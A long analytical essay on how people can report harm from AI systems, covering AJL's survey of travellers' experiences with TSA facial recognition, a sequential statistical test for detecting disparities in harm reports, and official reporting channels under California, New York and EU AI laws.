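The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing face-scanning devices at its airport checkpoints in 2023. At a standard checkpoint, the device photographs the traveller, and software compares the picture with the one on the traveller's identity document. TSA policy lets travellers decline and have an officer check the document instead, without losing their place in the queue. By May 2025, the programme had reached more than 250 airports.

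AJL launched its Freedom Flyers campaign in 2023. The campaign told travellers they could opt out and asked them to fill in a "TSA scorecard" about their experience, which AJL circulated through its website, social media, email and newsletters. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean reported the results in *Comply to Fly?* in July 2025.

On the scorecard, travellers reported whether they had seen a sign about the right to opt out, received clear information, and heard about the right from an officer. They also reported whether they had asked to opt out and whether the request had succeeded. Open questions let them describe what happened and any concerns. Respondents could let AJL share their story with everyone, only with partners such as law firms and journalists, or with nobody. This choice is a small step towards CRASH's aim of getting reports to people who can act on them.

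Annotators tagged the open answers by hand in four rounds, covering the opt-out, treatment by officers, concerns and benefits. They did not see the traveller's demographic details, the airport or the date, which reduced the risk of bias. But some tags, such as the one for hostile body language, required judgement, and the report gives no measure of how often two annotators agreed.

AJL received 864 responses between 2023 and 2 June 2025. Most of the analysis covers the 420 responses about flights from 1 March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational, and excludes experiences with border officers and at boarding gates. These responses came from 91 airports, including 49 from Boston, AJL's home city, and one each from 32 airports.

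| Subject | Finding | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | 233 saw no sign about the right to opt out | 420 respondents |
| Information | 311 received no clear information | 420 respondents |
| Spoken notice | 4 heard of the right from an officer | 420 respondents |
| Opt-out requests | 237 asked to opt out | 411 who said whether they had asked |
| Outcome of requests | 195 succeeded, 29 failed, 13 were unsure | 237 who asked |
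| Reasons for not asking | 83 did not know they could; 48 had no chance before the scan; 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences; 8 simply answered "no" | 174 who did not ask |
| Treatment | 130 described negative treatment and 64 respectful treatment (2 described both) | 192 who wrote about treatment |

Of the 187 people who saw a sign, 90 said they had still received no clear information. Twenty-three respondents reported that officers had told them something false, for example that the scan was mandatory or that opting out would put them on a list. Another 27 described an extra manual check after opting out, and in one case the delay contributed to a missed flight. Others had no trouble. When a traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out, the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

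The headline figure of 67% for negative treatment is a share of the 192 people who wrote about their treatment, and travellers whom officers politely waved through had less to write about. As a share of all 420 respondents, it is 31%. The 99% headline figure comes from a question about whether anyone had told travellers they could opt out, but the report also presents it as the share of travellers whom officers did not ask for consent. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement, *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), applies the 99% to "travelers" without limiting it to respondents.

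The scorecards are most informative about things travellers could see, such as signs and officers' behaviour. Respondents raised accuracy and bias mainly as worries, with 39 citing discrimination and 38 citing technical accuracy. Of the 196 who thought a camera might have scanned them, 65 did not know whether the technology had worked.

### The comparison with TSA's 97 complaints

In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, reported that TSA had identified 97 complaints about facial recognition from May 2023 to February 2024. TSA receives some 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, so 97 in ten months is very few. Buolamwini and colleagues compare this figure with their own 800-odd responses and infer that travellers had many concerns but no adequate way to report them to TSA. They cite the board's staff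 as sharing this view, and note that TSA's complaint channels had no category for facial recognition.

AJL's 864 responses run to June 2025, 15 months after the complaint count ends. The 310 responses from 2023 to February 2024, which AJL used to compare earlier flights with later ones, are a better match. Using that figure lowers the ratio of responses to complaints from about nine to one to about three to one.

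AJL also asked people for responses, and a scorecard is not necessarily a complaint. In the later period, 195 respondents opted out successfully and 64 described respectful treatment, which few people would write to TSA about. Most respondents (365 of 420) voiced a concern about the programme, but AJL had asked whether they had any.

A more basic problem is that none of the survey questions used for the report covered whether travellers had tried to complain to TSA, so the responses can't show that people tried and failed. In addition, 83 respondents did not know they could refuse, which suggests another explanation for the low count. Travellers who believe a scan is mandatory are less likely to complain that they had no choice, however good the complaint form is.

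AJL's inference is probably still right in part. Without a category, complaints are harder to file and harder for TSA to find afterwards, so 97 is a poor guide to how many travellers objected. That is enough to justify AJL's demand for a dedicated complaint procedure, even without the scorecards. The scorecards show that several hundred people were willing to describe their experience when asked, though it is unknown how many of them would have used a better TSA form.

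### What self-selected reports can establish

The respondents chose to take part, and many came through a campaign that promoted opting out. One credited AJL with teaching them that the scan was optional. Another said they would have felt uncomfortable asking to opt out if they had not attended a Freedom Flyers webinar. A high share of opt-out requests was therefore to be expected in this group, and the 58% of those answering the question who had asked to opt out is weak evidence of how often travellers in general do so.

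Self-selection could make AJL's percentages too high or too low, and nobody has measured its effects. People who know about the opt-out are more likely to look for a sign, so ordinary travellers may miss the signs even more often than respondents did. But people who have had a confrontation with an officer are more likely to fill in a scorecard, which pushes up the figures for bad treatment.

This does not matter for some conclusions. TSA's policy lets travellers decline without penalty, so a few credible accounts of officers calling the scan mandatory are enough to show that practice sometimes departs from policy. AJL did not verify each account, but similar stories from different airports make them more believable. The reports also reveal forms of the problem an outsider might not think to look for. For example, ten respondents noticed cameras pointing at the queue, where they could photograph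 people who intended to opt out, and TSA could easily check this.

Measuring how common these experiences are would require surveying a random sample of travellers or sending observers to a random sample of checkpoints. Comparing two periods of the same survey is somewhat safer than relying on a single percentage, provided that similar people respond in both. AJL found that reports of signs and clear information became more common after March 2024, while spoken notice remained very rare. But by then the campaign had had more time to teach its followers what to look for, so TSA may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

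### Detecting unequal harm from reports

From 2024, AJL let respondents give their age, race and gender. It found concerns and negative treatment in every group, but did not establish whether some groups fared worse. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) offers a statistical method for questions of this kind. Raji, who co-wrote AJL's bounty report, also co-wrote this paper.

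The method divides a group's share of reports by its share of everyone who could have reported, so the collector has to know who could have reported. If a group makes up 10% of users and files 25% of reports, the ratio is 2.5. The collector chooses a threshold, β, and tests whether the ratio exceeds it.

Reports arrive one at a time, and a collector will want to keep checking the tally. Each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm with an ordinary significance test. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the collector checks. One version works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group is below the threshold.

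Take the 10% group and a threshold of 2, so that the assumption allows it at most 20% of reports. The score starts at 1. One possible bet multiplies the score by 1.25 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9375 when it does not. If the group's true share is 20%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1.

The score then does not rise on average, and the chance that it will ever exceed 290 is at most 1 in 290. If the true share is 25%, the score tends to grow and would typically pass 290 after about 770 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in. A threshold of 290 suits a collector who tests 29 groups at once and accepts a 10% risk of ever wrongly flagging any of them, because 10% divided by 29 is 1 in 290.

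An alarm shows only that the group is over-represented among reporters. To infer anything about harm, the collector needs an assumption about reporting behaviour. Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per actual harm, counting mistaken reports too. Write b for the most by which the group's figure could exceed the average, as a multiple. Then

group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate ≥ β ÷ b.

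Suppose the test establishes a ratio of at least 2.5, and the group files at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as the average. Then its harm rate is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.67 times the average.

Suppose a system harms 400 of its 10,000 users, and the collector receives 200 reports, or one for every two harms. A group of 1,000 users files 50 of these reports. If the group reports harms at no more than 1.5 times the average rate, it files at most three reports for every four harms, so at least 67 people in the group were harmed. That is at least 6.7% of the group, compared with 4% of all users.

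The result depends heavily on b. If the group might file 2.5 times as many reports per harm as the average, the entire disparity could come from its readiness to report. Under-reporting can hide a real disparity. A group that suffers twice the average rate of harm but reports half as readily will supply its expected share of reports, and the test will probably miss the difference. This could easily happen with people who do not know that an algorithm was involved, or who fear the consequences of speaking up. The collector cannot determine b from the reports alone, and has to estimate it from other evidence or see how the conclusion changes under different values.

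Dai and colleagues tried the method on two datasets in which earlier studies had found the disparity. The first contained reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, submitted to the US vaccine safety system after Covid-19 vaccination. They ran the 2021 reports in their original order, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. At a threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors' case studies had first brought to attention. The vaccine system also has an advantage over any advocacy group's form, because health professionals and manufacturers have to report to it.

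The second test used real US mortgage decisions from 2019, but the researchers had to simulate the reports. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They tried three reporting patterns: in the first, rejected applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report; in the second, every rejected applicant reported; and in the third, those with the weakest finances were the most likely to report.

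At a threshold of 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the pattern. That group's true rate of harm was 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. At a threshold of 1.8, the test needed an average of about 4,600 to 16,400 reports to flag its first group.

By that standard, AJL's 420 scorecards might reveal a large disparity but would probably be too few to reveal a moderate one. AJL would also need to know who passes through the checkpoints and how readily each group responds to its campaign. When two groups have the same ratio, the test tends to flag the larger one sooner, so it tends to take longer to flag harm to small groups such as trans travellers. Because the method compares groups, it would not detect a failure that affects everyone equally, such as officers never mentioning the opt-out.

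An advocacy group with a sound statistical finding still depends on others to act on it. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues point out that an outside collector knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the system, but can apply media or legal pressure. They describe two projects that did so with crowdsourced data. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had more success, as its data helped drivers to organise and directly affected legislation.

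## Official reporting channels and how the advocates view them

An official channel takes reports to a public authority instead of a company or an advocacy group. Its main attraction is that a public authority can sometimes order a company to open its records. An advocacy group can publish what people tell it but doesn't have that power. The dismissed teacher, for example, would need to know how the rating tool scored other teachers, and a regulator with the right powers could find out. AJL called for official action on harm reports in general terms in 2022, and from one agency in particular in 2025.

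### AJL's survey of auditors

In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of people who evaluate AI systems against set criteria and report their findings. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and three were regulators. Researchers and advocates made up most of the rest.

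The respondents ranked 13 possible regulatory measures. They put mandatory audits first, a duty to tell people when an automated system is making decisions about them second, and systematic reporting of harm incidents third. This order makes sense from the teacher's point of view, since people who do not know that an algorithm rated them cannot report the harm it caused.

Auditors made little use of harm reports. Of the 46 who described their approach, 35% were unfamiliar with such reporting or left it out of their audits, and another 30% considered reports but did not treat them as critical. Of 43 auditors, 18 lacked access to reports made after a system went into use. One internal audit lead at a technology company wanted a standard place to report harms, and said that in the meantime auditors were "really relying on activists to be active".

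Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require AI vendors and operators to report harm incidents, and set up standards, databases and ways to make companies respond. The recommendation leaves open whether the teacher could report to the database directly. If she could not, the database would miss any harm that the companies didn't know about or didn't recognise as harm. The reporting requirement would at least cover both the vendor and the school, which fits the view of 86% of respondents that vendors and their clients share responsibility for harm.

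Other proposals are more explicit about who should take part. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for a national incident reporting system open to third parties. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) suggests that policymakers explore mandatory, standardised reporting for government agencies as well as private firms. By contrast, the Algorithmic Justice League's CRASH page lists recipients such as journalists and lawyers, but no regulator.

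Entries to Humane Intelligence's bounties go to the organisers and their partners. This is a choice about how to run a contest and is not evidence of what the nonprofit wants from regulators.

### The demand for a TSA complaint procedure

AJL's request to TSA was much more specific. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had recommended that TSA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), establish procedures to collect, investigate and answer complaints about facial recognition. The staff also wanted TSA to track complaints over time, look for patterns such as poor accuracy for a particular group or ineffective signs, and fix the problems it found.

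Two months later, Buolamwini and colleagues added a deadline, asking TSA to create a dedicated procedure for biometrics complaints, and another for responding to them, by December 2025. They asked that the complaint procedure also cover any other experimental biometric programme and accept complaints about past experiences.

The request to accept old complaints addresses a gap. TSA's *Complaint* form, as it stood in January 2025, gave people 180 days to report alleged discrimination. A traveller scanned in spring 2024 who learned from AJL's July 2025 report that the scan was optional would have missed the deadline by many months. The form also asked for contact details and warned that TSA might close the complaint of anyone who failed to cooperate. Investigators may well need to contact complainants, but the warning could deter travellers who already fear the consequences of refusing a scan.

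The board's staff recommended that the programme remain voluntary, but AJL wanted TSA to halt facial recognition at domestic checkpoints while the public debated it, and to require explicit consent for anything that followed. The complaint procedure was therefore a secondary demand for AJL. A better form would help travellers report an officer who told them the scan was mandatory, but it would not resolve whether TSA should use facial recognition at checkpoints.

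It is unclear whether TSA created the procedure by the deadline, but it did not end the programme. In late November 2026, Miller was still telling travellers in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (2026) that they could opt out, almost certainly without major repercussions.

### What the inspector general found

The more consequential official response came from the DHS inspector general, who audits the department. Twelve senators had written to the inspector general about TSA's facial recognition programme, and two months later, in a January 2025 letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, the inspector general's office announced an audit of it (DHS OIG, 2025). The office said it chooses projects based on factors including requests from Congress, complaints to its hotline, and reports from non-governmental organisations.

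The office published a summary in September 2026 but classified the detailed findings. Cope and Ladun (2026) write in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the audit found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* that a vendor could extract pictures of travellers' passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge.

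Travellers could not have seen this from the checkpoint, so a complaint form would not have revealed it. An audit of the data system, in turn, would probably not have revealed an officer mocking someone for opting out. The letter does suggest one way to connect the two kinds of evidence, since complaints can influence which programmes the office audits. AJL's July 2025 report cannot have prompted this audit, however, because the office had announced it six months earlier.

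### What the newer AI laws cover

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have created reporting duties specifically for AI. The rules differ in who may report and what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models must; members of the public may | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's |
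| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers must, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers that break the law face fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must, normally within 15 days | Serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | A national market surveillance authority | The provider must investigate and correct the problem |
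| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | A national market surveillance authority | The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision |

SB 53 is unusual in giving the public a way to report incidents involving frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that require the most computation, but its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers, for example, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The person reporting also has to explain why the incident qualifies.

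The dismissed teacher could not use the public reporting route in California's SB 53, because the rating tool is unlikely to be a frontier model and losing a job is not a bodily injury. The man whom police arrested after a false face match would have the same trouble. This route is therefore not the general harm-reporting channel that AJL's survey respondents wanted. New York's law also addresses catastrophic harm from the largest models, so it would not help either person.

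European law comes closer. If the two cases had happened in the EU, both systems would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists tools that evaluate workers and many police uses of biometric identification. Article 73 would require the vendor to report an incident that breached anti-discrimination law. But that duty depends on the vendor learning of the case and accepting that its system contributed, and the teacher has no control over either.

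Article 85 lets the teacher or the arrested man complain directly. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, contained no such right, and AlgorithmWatch was among the civil society groups that pressed for one. But the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and a tool that the vendor has tested and documented as the Act requires can still misjudge a particular teacher. Article 85 also doesn't entitle a successful complainant to compensation or a new decision. Article 86 may be more immediately useful to the teacher, because it gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

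The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and policing, to as late as December 2027. Any postponement also weakens the right to complain, because a vendor cannot breach requirements that do not yet apply.

### The case for going straight to an authority

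If harm reports go only to the company, the company decides whether anyone else learns of them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found this a poor basis for accountability. In their survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that were never made, and 65% said the organisations they audited would not commit to a deadline for fixing problems. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

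Companies may also prefer not to know about the harm they cause. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the interviewers that lawyers would block internal audits to keep "plausible deniability around harm". Others described the same reluctance. This reluctance is a strong argument against relying on companies to report their own incidents, as Article 73 largely does. A company that avoids investigating complaints will have fewer incidents to report, so it will look safer on paper than a competitor that investigates them all.

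Raji pointed out that the people harmed are also often not the customers. Complaints from the teacher or the arrested man matter to the vendor mainly if the school or the police department takes them up, and those customers have reasons to defend their own decisions. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. Most of those respondents were researchers and advocates, who might be expected to think so, but some of the internal auditors interviewed said much the same.

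An authority can also see more than any one company or customer. If ten school districts buy the same tool and each receives two complaints, each district may dismiss its two as isolated cases, but an authority that receives all 20 has a reason to examine the tool.

### When the authority runs the system

Direct reporting is much less attractive when the authority itself causes the harm, as it does in many of the cases that concern AJL. A traveller who complains to TSA about a face scan is complaining to the agency that bought the cameras and trained the officers. In one of CRASH's examples, a court keeps a woman in prison before her trial after a biased risk assessment. The wrongful arrest also involves a public body using the software.

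Internal oversight does not reliably solve the problem. In *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, pointed out that the DHS chief privacy officer had not carried out a review of TSA's facial recognition required by the department's own directive. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the department removed that directive from its website in February 2025.

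Sending the complaint to a body outside the programme would be better. The inspector general's audit shows that such a body can uncover a serious problem, although the audit took 20 months and its details are withheld from the public. It also examined the system as a whole, so it would have done nothing for a traveller who missed a flight after opting out.

The form's wording can also be an obstacle. TSA's form, for example, lacked a category for facial recognition. Adding one is easy, and AJL's demand for it is hard to argue against. But the same obstacle will return with each new technology unless the form also lets people describe a problem in their own words and somebody reads the answers.

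The lack of a remedy is more serious than either of these. A regulator may use the teacher's complaint to improve the tool for next year's teachers while the dismissal stands. Article 85 and the inspector general's hotline both work this way, and people deserve to know that before they take the time to describe how they lost a job. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that audit standards check for working appeals against automated decisions, which would help the teacher more than any database of incidents. Only 46% of the auditors they surveyed examined whether appeals processes were adequate.

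### Objections to a public channel

An agency that invites reports from everyone may receive more than it can read. A well-designed form can reduce the work of triage, but the agency still needs staff to investigate. If the legislature doesn't fund them, the channel will mostly produce a backlog. That is a reason to fund the channel, though a government with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer to spend the money on inspections.

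Many reports will also be impossible to verify from what the reporter knows. The insurance customer in AlgorithmWatch's sample message, for example, only suspects that software raised the price. Such reports alone would not justify punishing a company, but an authority needs much less certainty to inspect one, and it can request the records that the customer lacks. It should still be careful about publishing unchecked accusations and about assuming that the groups that complain most are harmed most.

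Confidentiality is a harder problem because reporters and companies both have something to protect. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention two models for audit results that would also suit harm reports. Food safety inspectors publish their findings, while the airline industry keeps safety audits in a database that vetted parties can consult on request. For harm reports, an authority could publish counts and confirmed findings for each system while keeping names and medical or employment details private. California is taking a more cautious approach under SB 53, with its Office of Emergency Services set to publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. This summary protects companies well but may not tell a teacher whether others have complained about the same product.

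Another objection is that people can already complain to official agencies. In the United States, a teacher who suspects racial bias can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination at work. In Europe, AlgorithmWatch refers people to equality bodies. These agencies have investigators and can rely on established law, so a separate channel for AI complaints could leave people worse off if it drew complaints away from them. But the agencies do not cover every case. A tool that rates teachers almost at random may treat every race and sex equally badly, and a teacher dismissed because of its ratings would then have no discrimination claim.

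Sending each harm report to an agency with expertise in its field could avoid much of the overlap. In the survey, 73% of respondents preferred having several such agencies regulate AI audits to having one central body do it. The teacher's report would then go to an employment agency and the traveller's to an agency with expertise in airports. People would need help finding the right agency, so the system would need a shared entry point that forwards reports.

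### Safe harbour and shared reports

Useful reporting also requires legal protection, and the kind depends on who is reporting. Researchers who test systems in good faith need a safe harbour. One journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the main barrier was probably legal, because collecting public data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service and could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act. The journalist said the work still carried legal risk.

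The teacher has tested nothing, so a safe harbour for researchers offers no protection. Someone who reports an employer's software needs protection from retaliation, as does a vendor employee who knows that the scores are unreliable. Only 24% of the auditors surveyed checked whether whistleblower protection was sufficient.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, an open-source system that is the most developed attempt at a shared entry point for reports. Its researchers had earlier argued for legally protecting good-faith research and for extending coordinated disclosure from security flaws to safety problems. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that these collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Someone who found a flaw affecting a dozen developers might need a day or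 more to fill in all the forms.

FLARE-AI asks a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The system suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses which ones to use. Recipients can include several developers, public incident databases, and bodies that coordinate the response to security flaws, such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For child sexual abuse material, the system refuses the content and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

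The design answers several of the objections. Reporters do not have to decide in advance whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident", and recipients get structured information they can sort by machine. Sending one report to several places also makes it harder for a single company to bury it. But the system Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026 was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

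FLARE-AI accepts reports about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. The teacher's rating tool and the police face matcher are each built for one task, so neither case would fit. FLARE-AI could in principle route such reports to recipients such as an employment regulator or a police oversight body. Somebody would have to add those recipients and persuade them to take part, and a legislature would have to decide what obligations they have to the person who reports.
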